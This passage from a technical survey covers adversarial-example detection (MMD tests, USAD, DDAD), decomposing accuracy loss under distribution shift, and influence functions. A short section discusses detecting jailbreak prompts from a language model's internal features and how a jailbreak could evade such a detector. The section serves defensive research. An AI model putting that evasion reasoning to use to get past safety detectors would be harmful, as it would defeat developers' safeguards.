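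The second correction was to tune the kernel for power. Gao and colleagues chose ε₀ and the two bandwidths to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the MMD estimate varies between samples. A large MMD is weak evidence of a difference if the estimate varies just as much by chance. They tuned the kernel on one part of the data and ran the test on the rest, since using the same data for both would exaggerate the significance.

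The third correction deals with dependence. An attacker can make several adversarial versions of one photograph, and these are not independent. An ordinary permutation test assumes independence, and Gao and colleagues found that its false-alarm rate rose above 5% on dependent data. They replaced the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random weights:

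W_t = e^(−1/l) W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) ε_t

Each weight is partly a copy of the previous one and partly random noise, ε_t. The constant l controls how long the correlation between weights lasts. With l = 10, the correlation is 0.90 between neighbouring weights and 0.37 between weights ten places apart. The resampled values therefore preserve the dependence between neighbouring inputs. This correction controls false alarms but does not make the test more sensitive, so the first two corrections must explain why the test detects attacks that earlier tests missed.

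For each of six attacks, the corrected test had the highest power of the tests compared, using batches of 500 images. It also worked when the features came from a network other than the one under attack. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit, between 6 and 20 on a scale of 255. Carlini and Wagner instead searched for the smallest change that would work, so the new results do not fully address theirs.

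Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to both fool the classifier and reduce the MMD. The test still detected it, and only 61% of the altered images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. However, the attack could only target a version of the test with a fixed kernel, because the full test retunes its kernel on each new batch.

### Adding spread and sensitivity to noise

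Retuning on each batch takes data, and the corrected test is weak when the batch is small. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the problem comes from MMD comparing the average positions of two samples in the space defined by the kernel. Adversarial examples may instead differ from clean ones mainly in how widely their features spread or how strongly those features react to noise. USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) measures these two properties directly.

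Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between pairs of clean images, 0.80 between pairs in the new batch, and 0.74 between a clean image and a new one. The new batch is more tightly clustered, but the squared MMD is only 0.70 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. With a small batch, a value like that could easily arise by chance.

USAD's first statistic, the variance discrepancy, leaves out the similarity between the two samples. The spread V of a sample is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity of different images. With the kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, the similarity of an image to itself is 1, so the spreads in the example are 0.30 and 0.20. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference:

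VD = (V_clean − V_batch)² = (0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.01

Squaring means that the test responds whether the attack makes the features more spread out or less.

The second statistic measures how the features of each image respond to noise. Zhou and colleagues add faint random noise to an image 200 times, with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255, and compute the features f each time. They then calculate the covariance matrix of the 200 results:

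Σ_x = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_k (f(x + δ_k) − f̄)(f(x + δ_k) − f̄)ᵀ

Here K is 200, δ_k is the k-th random noise pattern and f̄ is the average of the noisy features. The matrix describes how far and in which directions the features move. Many adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, where Zhou and colleagues expect the features to be less stable. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is the squared MMD between the matrices of the clean images and those of the batch.

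To combine the statistics, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly draw two separate samples of clean images and calculate VD and PCD between them. This shows how much each varies by chance and how far they rise and fall together. They put these variances and the covariance into a matrix S and calculate

T = (VD, PCD) S⁻¹ (VD, PCD)ᵀ

If the two statistics were uncorrelated on clean data, T would be the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance. If they tend to rise together on clean data, a rise in both increases T by less.

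A permutation test with 100 shuffles then sets the threshold while S stays fixed. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for independent clean images from the same distribution as the reference set. Gao and colleagues showed that this guarantee no longer holds when inputs are dependent, so USAD could raise too many false alarms on consecutive frames from one camera.

### Small batches and adaptive attacks

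Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. The table gives the power with 10, 20 and 50 inputs, all adversarial. In the adaptive columns, the attacker tried to fool the classifier while keeping each row's statistic small.

| Test | Ordinary attack, 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | Adaptive attack, 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
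|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MMD with two combined kernels | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| PCD alone | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

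Against the ordinary attack, the variance discrepancy alone does as well as the full USAD method. The second statistic matters when the attacker adapts. An attacker can easily restore normal variance, but it is harder to make the features stable under noise while still fooling the classifier. An attack on USAD has to do both, which may explain why USAD keeps more detection power than either statistic alone.

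USAD can perform worse than the figure of 0.818 with 10 inputs suggests. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues used an adaptive attack that also tried to keep the total change small. USAD detected only 44.8% of the batches, even with 50 inputs in each. A recent detector that judges inputs one at a time caught none of the adversarial examples. These results fit Carlini and Wagner's earlier experience that a detector's measured strength depends heavily on how researchers build the attack.

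Detection is also harder when an ordinary attack makes smaller changes. When changes were limited to 1 or 2 out of 255, USAD's power with 50 inputs was just under 0.80. When Zhou and colleagues added MMD as a third statistic, power at the lower limit fell from 0.769 to 0.611. MMD added little signal in this case, and its random variation made the combined result less reliable.

USAD needs access to the model's features, so an auditor who sees only the answers cannot use it. It took 0.13 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the variance discrepancy alone.

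### When most of the batch is clean

An attacker may hide a few adversarial examples among many ordinary inputs. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by replacing part of a 50-input batch with clean images. The table gives the share of batches that each test flagged.

| Test | 0% clean | 40% clean | 60% clean | 80% clean | 100% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 0.828 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
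| PCD alone | 0.996 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

When 80% of the inputs in a batch are clean, the MMD test and PCD flag batches at about the rate expected by chance. USAD detects 35% of the batches, less than half the rate of the variance discrepancy alone, because PCD adds mostly noise. An analyst who expects an unsophisticated attack diluted with clean inputs would therefore do better with the variance discrepancy alone, though USAD is safer against an adaptive attacker.

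A larger batch helps, but only up to a point. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, the difference the test must detect shrinks roughly in proportion to η. Random variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m the number of inputs in the batch. Detecting half the adversarial share therefore requires about four times the effective sample size.

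With 100 reference images, the effective sample size is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000. It cannot exceed 100 however large the batch is, so the analyst also has to enlarge the reference set to increase it further. Zhou and colleagues measured USAD's power with 100 reference images and a stronger attack, which could change pixel values by up to 8 out of 255.

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
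|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

The formulas also imply that the variance discrepancy can miss some batches containing adversarial examples. The spread of a mixture of two clusters exceeds the weighted average of their spreads by η(1 − η) times the squared MMD between them. If the adversarial features are more tightly clustered than the clean ones, this extra spread can cancel the difference. Suppose the clean spread is 0.30, the adversarial spread is 0.20 and the squared MMD between the two groups is 0.125. A batch with 20% adversarial examples (η = 0.2) then has a spread of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30, the same as a clean batch.

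### Harmless shifts that look like attacks

None of these statistics is specific to attacks. In Grosse and colleagues' first measurements on MNIST, the MMD from the original digits was 0.60 for their strongest fast gradient sign attack but 2.16 for digits they had only subsampled.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD's two statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs of the same ten classes. With a 5% threshold, PCD flagged 7.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and the variance discrepancy flagged 9.8%, while both flagged every adversarial batch. The adversarial batches produced much larger values, so the researchers could raise the threshold until only 1% of the harmless batches were flagged and still detect more than 99% of the adversarial ones.

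This works only if the analyst has examples of the harmless changes to expect. The change in CIFAR-10.1 is mild, and a change from day to night could be far larger. Larger batches also make the test more sensitive to such changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the null hypothesis of identical distributions with one that allows a tolerable difference, but they leave the formal test for future work.

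To find the cause of an alarm, the analyst can split each of USAD's two statistics into contributions from individual inputs and inspect the inputs with the largest contributions first. The false-alarm guarantee applies only to the whole batch, so a large contribution does not prove that an input is adversarial.

### Using the same distance to train a denoiser

Rejecting a whole batch also discards its clean inputs. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, propose cleaning suspicious batches instead, using the kernel that Gao and colleagues developed. Training has three steps:

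1. Make adversarial examples from the training data and tune the kernel so that MMD separates them from clean examples as reliably as possible.
2. Add random noise to the adversarial examples and pass them through a denoiser, a network that outputs a corrected image.
3. Train the denoiser to reduce both the MMD between its outputs and clean images and the classifier's error on those outputs.

In use, the system compares each incoming batch with a batch of clean held-out images. If the MMD is below a threshold, the inputs go straight to the classifier. Otherwise the denoiser processes all of them first.

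Zhang and colleagues base the method on a bound for two-class problems. If an attack never changes the correct label, the error rate on adversarial inputs is at most the error rate on clean inputs plus a distance d between the two distributions. An attacker who makes d small enough to escape detection would therefore also limit how much the attack can raise the error rate.

However, the bound uses a different distance from MMD. This distance ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 2 whenever the two distributions have no possible images in common. The experiments on artificial letters described earlier suggest that this happens often, because most attacks moved images out of the set of possible letters. In such cases the bound is uninformative, because the error rate is always at most 2 plus the clean error. Two distributions can also have a small MMD and still be at the maximum distance of 2. The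 evidence for the defence therefore comes from its measured results.

The table compares the method with the competing method that had the highest robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs an attacker has altered within a stated limit. The attackers knew the whole defence and could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet.

| Test | DDAD, clean accuracy | DDAD, robust accuracy | Best rival, clean accuracy | Best rival, robust accuracy |
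|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 94.2% | 67.5% | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 93.9% | 67.7% | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 53.9% | 70.7% | 42.2% |

The gain on ImageNet is large, but on the larger CIFAR-10 network the method leads in robust accuracy by only about one percentage point, and its own results had a standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs. When the limit was on the total size of the change instead, the lead was less than one point with both networks. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method more strictly, reporting the worse of its results against two kinds of attack, while they tested the best CIFAR-10 rivals in the table against only one. Even so, leads this small are weak evidence that the method is better.

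Clean accuracy stays high because the system leaves most clean batches unchanged. This requires enough inputs to judge a batch, and Zhang and colleagues found that results became stable only with about 100. Batches that mix clean and adversarial inputs are harder to handle. As the adversarial share rose from zero to about 30%, overall accuracy fell from above 90% to about 80%, because the detector often passed the whole batch as clean. Above that share, the system usually denoised the whole batch, and accuracy declined slowly to about 70%.

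Overall accuracy can hide errors on adversarial inputs. Suppose 10 of the 100 inputs in a batch are adversarial and the batch passes as clean. The classifier may get all 10 wrong and still score about 85% overall if it is 94% accurate on the other 90. An attacker who needs only one stop sign misread could benefit from hiding the altered image among clean ones.

### Jailbreak prompts and internal features

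A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Analysts can apply the same statistical approach to jailbreaks, because a language model also represents each input as lists of numbers. The analyst runs a reference set of benign prompts through the model, records their features at a chosen layer, and compares the features of new prompts with these, one prompt at a time or in batches from the same account.

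Two experiments on the same model could disagree about whether jailbreaks are separable from benign prompts because their benign prompts differ. An adversarial photograph usually stays close to a clean original, but a jailbreak can use any wording. It may be unusually long, contain strange characters or ask the model to play a role. If the benign prompts are short everyday questions, a detector could separate the two groups by length alone, much as border pixels were enough to identify adversarial digits. If they include long stories and harmless role-play, the features of the two groups might overlap. A fairer test would include harmful and harmless requests, each with and without jailbreak-style wording, to show whether the detector responds to the harm or to the style.

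Even a detector that separates jailbreaks from ordinary prompts well may not be good enough to judge single prompts. If jailbreaks are rare, most flags can be false alarms, as with OOD inputs. Testing batches of prompts from one account could help, but an attacker can dilute a batch with ordinary questions.

A detector's robustness to an adaptive attack depends mainly on whether it uses features that the jailbreak needs in order to work. If it relies on a typical writing style, the attacker can easily change the style. If the model complies even though its internal features still mark the request as harmful, the detector has a more durable signal. But a jailbreak may work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, in which case the same change also helps the prompt evade the detector. An evaluation should therefore count an attack as successful only if the prompt both evades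 the detector and obtains the forbidden answer.

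## Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

An analyst may know that the test data contain more night photographs than the training data without knowing how many of the extra errors come from them. That number matters when choosing a remedy, because giving existing night photographs more weight in training takes less work than collecting and labelling new ones.

Let r_p(x) be the model's error rate on input x if labels follow the training relation p(y | x), and r_q(x) its error rate if they follow the test relation q(y | x). If E_p and E_q are averages over the training and test inputs, the rise in error splits into two terms:

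E_q[r_q(x)] − E_p[r_p(x)] = (E_q[r_p(x)] − E_p[r_p(x)]) + E_q[r_q(x) − r_p(x)]

In the first term on the right, the inputs change and the old relation stays, so the term measures the accuracy lost to covariate shift. In the second, the test inputs stay and the relation changes, so the term measures the accuracy lost to outcome shift. The training error should be measured on held-out examples, because otherwise the split would count overfitting as a shift.

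Suppose 90% of the training photographs are day scenes, with 5% error, and 10% are night scenes, with 30% error. The test set is half day and half night, and the error on night scenes rises to 40%.

| Mix of photographs | Relation at night | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Old | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% | 7.5% |
| Test | Old | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% | 17.5% |
| Test | New | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% | 22.5% |

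The error rises by 15 points. Of these, 10 come from the larger share of night photographs and 5 from the changed relation at night.

The analyst could also change the relation first. With the training mix and the new relation, the error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, so outcome shift accounts for 1 point of the increase and covariate shift for 14. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the earlier split multiplies the 10-point rise in error at night by the test set's share of night photographs, while this one multiplies it by the training set's share.

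Economists have long used the same split, called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps between groups. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) examined how much the order matters. In each of 139 subsets of intensive-care patients, they divided the difference in death rates between men and women into a part explained by measurements at admission and a remainder. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign with the order in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With a pretrained transformer, there were reversals in 76 subsets, and they were significant in 19. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both orders. Averaging them would give 12 and 3 points in the example, but it can hide a contradiction between the two.

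The split also depends on which variables the analyst records. Suppose that in both data sets, the error on night photographs is 25% when it is dry and 50% when it rains. If it rains in 20% of the training set's night photographs and 60% of the test set's, the night error is 30% in the training set and 40% in the test set. An analyst who records only day and night finds an outcome shift, while one who also records rain finds only a covariate shift.

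### Comparing the relations on shared inputs

Both orders need an error rate that the data may not supply. If the test set includes snow scenes and the training data have none, no labelled example shows what the error in snow would have been under the training relation. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both sets. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), defines a shared distribution s:

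s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is zero wherever either distribution is zero. Nobody can collect examples from s directly, so the method reweights the ones that exist:

1. Train a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x comes from the test set when both sets are equally represented.
2. Weight each labelled training example by π(x) and each labelled test example by 1 − π(x). Inputs that the classifier confidently places in their own set count for little.
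3. Use the weighted averages of the errors to estimate E_s[r_p(x)] and E_s[r_q(x)].

These weights stay between 0 and 1. Ordinary importance weights, q(x)/p(x), can be very large, so a few rare training examples may dominate the result. The rise in error then has three terms:

(E_s[r_p(x)] − E_p[r_p(x)]) + E_s[r_q(x) − r_p(x)] + (E_q[r_q(x)] − E_s[r_q(x)])

In the example, the formula for s gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.321 for day and 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.083 for night. Dividing each value by their sum gives a shared distribution of 79.4% day and 20.6% night. The error on this distribution is 10.1% under the old relation and 12.2% under the new one.

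| Term | Points in the example | What a large value suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs to shared inputs | 2.6 | The test set has more of the hard cases already in the training data | Reweight the training data |
| Old relation to new relation | 2.1 | The same inputs now have different labels, or different chances of each label | Label new data or add a missing variable |
| Shared inputs to test inputs | 10.3 | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training | Collect and label those inputs |

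The error at night still rises by 10 points, but night photographs make up only 20.6% of the shared distribution, compared with 50% of the test set. The outcome term therefore falls from 5 points to 2.1. The other 2.9 points move into the third term, which counts the extra night photographs at their new error rate.

The formula for s is also a choice. If s were proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the outcome term would be 1.7 points. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on this choice.

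### Tests of DISDE

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on three employment models, each tested under a shift whose cause they knew. The first is the West Virginia model mentioned earlier, which had no data on education and did worse in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. They tested the other two, whose training data had too many young people, on the general population. The table gives the terms in percentage points.

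| Training data | Training to shared | Outcome | Shared to test | Remedy tried | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight | 69% to 80% |

In the first case, the outcome term has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Adding education restored the accuracy without retraining on labels from Maryland.

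The third case shows that the terms only loosely indicate which remedy will work. The largest term pointed to collecting new data, but reweighting the existing data worked well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that how the loss is divided between the two covariate terms can be arbitrary. When both terms are sizeable, it makes sense to try reweighting first because it requires no new data.

DISDE can also help explain why a remedy fails. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the features of two networks that classify land use from satellite images. With ordinary training, the two covariate terms were 2.8 and 4.6 points, and the outcome term was about zero. Adversarial training cut the covariate terms to 0.3 and 1.5, but the outcome term rose to 5.3, so the total loss of accuracy hardly changed.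 Apparently, adversarial training had made the relationship between features and land use differ between the two sets of images.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to tables of census and traffic data. Outcome shift accounted for over half the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of training and test sets where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They suspect missing variables are the reason. For example, a model trained in California to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well each person speaks English reduced the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. Liu and colleagues expect outcome shift to be less common in images, which usually contain most of what people need to label them.

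### Finding the affected subgroups and variables

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a hospital model whose accuracy falls only from 85% to 83% overall but much further for some patients. Their method, SHIFT, searches for such groups in two stages. The analyst first sets a minimum subgroup size, such as 5% of the data, and a minimum loss of accuracy, such as 5 percentage points.

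The first stage tests separately whether covariate shift and outcome shift have each caused a loss above that limit in any sufficiently large subgroup. To avoid checking every possible subgroup, SHIFT uses part of the data to find a promising one, then tests it on the rest. For outcome shift, it finds this subgroup by fitting models that predict r_p(x) and r_q(x) and selecting the inputs for which the predicted rise exceeds the limit.

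If the first stage finds a subgroup, the second looks for variables that explain the loss. SHIFT models a shift in a few variables at a time and tests whether that shift accounts for the loss, to within the chosen limit, in every large enough subgroup. A set of variables remains a possible explanation unless the test rejects it. Small samples tend to leave more candidates because the tests have too little power to rule them out.

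In simulations with 8,000 examples from each distribution, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 6% for an MMD test. For a covariate shift, the figures were 94% and 46%. The comparison favours SHIFT because the MMD test was not designed to detect losses in subgroups. Singh and colleagues report that SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with 74% accuracy for the outcome shift but only 42% for the covariate shift, so it usually detected that the covariate shift affected some subgroup but identified the subgroup's members poorly.

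SHIFT was then applied to a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. The model's accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana, and 19.4 points lower for one subgroup that made up about half the population. Demographic variables might explain both kinds of shift. Using those variables to update the model only for the affected subgroup raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it for everyone gave 0.73. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the subgroup update is uncertain.

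In a second case, a model that predicts unplanned readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals' data systems extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this discrepancy, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup.

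### Bounding the effect of replacing a model

Retraining on new data can make a model worse on the old data. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a hospital that updates a model with images from another hospital's new scanners and needs it to keep working for its own patients. TRACE bounds the change in average loss on the original distribution, assuming that the shift is purely a covariate shift. Leaving out terms for sampling error, the bound is

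|R_new − R_old| ≤ G_old + G_new + L·M + (K_old + K_new)·W

- R_old and R_new are the two models' average losses on the original distribution.
- G_old and G_new are the gaps between each model's loss on its own training and validation data. Large gaps suggest overfitting, for which the remedy is stronger regularisation.
- M is the average distance between the two models' outputs on the new data, and L is a constant that depends on the loss. A large M suggests that retraining changed the model too much, so the developers could try a lower learning rate.
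- W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the original inputs to match the new ones. K_old and K_new measure how sharply each model's loss responds to changes in the input. A large product means the new data may be too far from the original data for a safe update.

The terms add up to an upper limit on the change. A large term shows that a factor could have contributed a lot, but its actual contribution may be smaller. In practice, the change may also exceed the limit, because the method estimates K from the 99th percentile of the measured sensitivities, and the true maximum may be higher.

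The limit was also loose in the experiments. On two artificial data sets, the values that Anjidani and colleagues list are between 34 and 131 times the true change. Their formula for the difference in the model's weights implies that halving a small shift halves the limit but cuts the true change to about a quarter. This contradicts their argument, based on a linear example, that the limit still shrinks at the same rate as the true change.

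TRACE did better at ranking updates. The researchers fine-tuned 20 versions of a photograph classifier on sketches and counted an update as harmful if its loss on photographs rose by more than 0.13. A score based on M and W separated the 11 harmful updates from the other 9 perfectly (AUROC 1.00). W was nearly the same for every version, so M accounted for almost all of the separation. A simple score based on the model's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.98.

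In another experiment, M was misleading. The researchers adapted a model to paintings, using two methods to choose which paintings to label. After 150 labels, the version with the larger output distance (55 versus 47) had the smaller change in error on photographs (2.2 points versus 6.8). These results support M as a rough warning sign for similar updates, but they do not show that TRACE can identify the cause of a loss.

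### Where the split can mislead

Little overlap between the data sets makes any split unreliable. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 held-out training photographs are night scenes, while the test set is still half night. The estimate of the old error rate at night then has a standard error of about 14 points, so the two-term formula gives an outcome term of 5 points with a standard error of about 7. DISDE avoids that noise, but night scenes now make up only 0.3% of the shared distribution, and the outcome term is 0.03 points. A small outcome term therefore does not show that the relation is stable on the inputs that matter most in the test set. To check whether it is, the analyst needs more labelled night photographs from the original source.

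The domain classifier can also make the reweighting unreliable. It might separate two sets of photographs almost perfectly by a trivial detail, such as how the camera compresses its files. Nearly all the weights would then be close to zero, and the result would depend on the few photographs that the classifier could not place confidently. Chen (2021) notes in *MANDOLINE* that importance weighting also works poorly when inputs have many dimensions or the sets do not overlap. The analyst can use the model's features or a few recorded conditions instead of the pixels, but the split then covers only differences in those features or conditions.

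Without test labels, the analyst can reweight the training errors to match the test inputs but cannot measure the outcome term. In the day and night example, the analyst would predict an error of 17.5% when the true error is 22.5%.

A fault in the data pipeline can make such estimates worse than assuming that performance has not changed. Leest and colleagues used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. When they simulated users becoming less active, importance weighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01 on average. They then simulated a software fault that set recorded activity to zero for half the users. The average error rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Many users recorded as inactive were still active and likely to stay, so recorded activity now had a different relation to the outcome. If labels had been available, a split would have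 classed this as outcome shift, even though the remedy is to repair the software.

A statistical split also does not establish what caused the change. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes two processes in which the same model suffers exactly the same loss. In one, the inputs cause the labels and the distribution of inputs changes. In the other, the labels cause the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and the distribution of labels changes. The second process also changes p(y | x), so the two-term formula would show an outcome shift even if the disease still produces the same symptoms. The paper's method requires the analyst to specify which variables cause which, then averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could occur.

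Even a real outcome shift may come from the people who label the data. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a model that outlines brain lesions and scores badly at a new hospital. The scanner may be different, or the radiologists may draw the outlines differently. If the new outlines are inconsistent, the hospital should agree on a labelling standard and correct the outlines before anyone retrains the model.

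## Estimating the influence of training examples on errors

Splitting the lost accuracy can show that most of the new errors fall on night photographs, but not which training examples led the model to misclassify them. The exact test for one example is to leave it out, retrain the model and measure the errors again. With 50,000 training images, testing them all would take 50,001 training runs, including one on the full set. At an hour per run, that is nearly six years of computing.

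Retraining a model once without an example is not enough to measure that example's influence, because training is partly random. The initial parameters and the order of the examples usually differ between runs, so two runs on the same data give different models. Suppose accuracy on night photographs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and leaving out one example changes the average by 0.1 points. The analyst would need about 200 runs with the example and 200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

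Data attribution methods estimate how training examples influence a model's errors, using one or a few trained models. Many build on the influence function, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces to the robust statistics of the 1970s.

### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Now give one training example z an extra weight ε:

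θ_ε = argmin_θ [(1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)]

Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and ε = −1/n removes z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/n) Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when z is removed, and the chain rule turns this into a change in the loss on a test example:

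change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- The gradient of the training loss, ∇L(z, θ̂), describes how strongly and in which direction z pulls on the parameters. If the model already fits z perfectly, this gradient is zero and removing z changes nothing.
- The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement. Where the average loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place. Where it is nearly flat, the same pull moves them much further.
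- The gradient of the test loss converts the movement into a change in the error under study.

A positive result means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z is helpful. Many papers report the effect of adding weight to z instead, which reverses the sign.

### A worked example

Fitting the line y = wx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and the outlier (4, 0) gives w = Σxy / Σx² = 14/30 = 0.467. Without the outlier, w would be 1 and the line would pass through the other three points exactly.

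With the loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient for one point is (wx − y)x. For the outlier, this is 1.867 × 4 = 7.467. The second derivative for each point is x², so H is the average of x², 30/4 = 7.5. The estimated change in w from removing the outlier is (1/4) × 7.467 / 7.5 = 0.249. This would raise w to 0.716, but the estimated rise is less than half of the true rise.

| Point removed | Leverage | Predicted w | True w | Share of the true change predicted |
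|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.03 | 0.449 | 0.448 | 97% |
| (2, 2) | 0.13 | 0.396 | 0.385 | 87% |
| (3, 3) | 0.30 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 70% |
| (4, 0) | 0.53 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 47% |

The influence formula uses a Hessian that still includes the point being removed. Without that point, the total loss has less curvature, so w moves further than the formula predicts. In least squares, the true change in w is exactly the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, or its share of the total curvature (here x²/Σx²). For the outlier, the true change is 0.249 / (1 − 0.533) = 0.533, which brings w to 1.

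Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction more widely. They trained logistic regression models on fixed features of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted. The rescaled estimates closely matched the results of refitting, while the ordinary influence estimates were usually too small. The two estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters or regularisation was strong. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so a model with nearly as many parameters as examples has an average leverage close to 1. Ordinary influence can then miss most of the effect of removing an example.

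Because influence estimates understate some points' effects more than others', they can also rank points in the wrong order. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a regression in which influence estimates rank one point first, but removing the highest-leverage point changes the prediction more. For example, a point with an estimated effect of 0.30 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of 0.33. The outlier above has a lower estimate, 0.25, but a true effect of 0.53.

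Rescaling does not fully correct the estimates for groups of points. Removing (3, 3) and (4, 0) together leaves two points on the line y = x, so w becomes 1. Adding the two rescaled effects to the original w gives only 0.467 − 0.229 + 0.533 = 0.771, because each effect is calculated with the other point still in the training set.

An estimate for one test example can also be accurate by luck. At the test point (5, 5), the loss is 3.56. The formula predicts that removing the outlier will lower it by 3.32, and it actually falls by 3.56. The prediction is close because two errors partly cancel. The formula underestimates how far w moves, but it also doesn't account for the loss flattening out as w approaches 1.

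### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers often stop before the loss reaches a minimum, and a network's loss usually has directions with no curvature or negative curvature. H may then have no inverse, or its inverse may give a change in the wrong direction. A small change in the data can also lead training to a different minimum, which derivatives at the old minimum can't predict.

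Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the usual fix is to replace the Hessian H with G + λI, where G approximates H without negative curvature and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that such fixes change what the estimate measures, so it no longer corresponds to leaving out one example.

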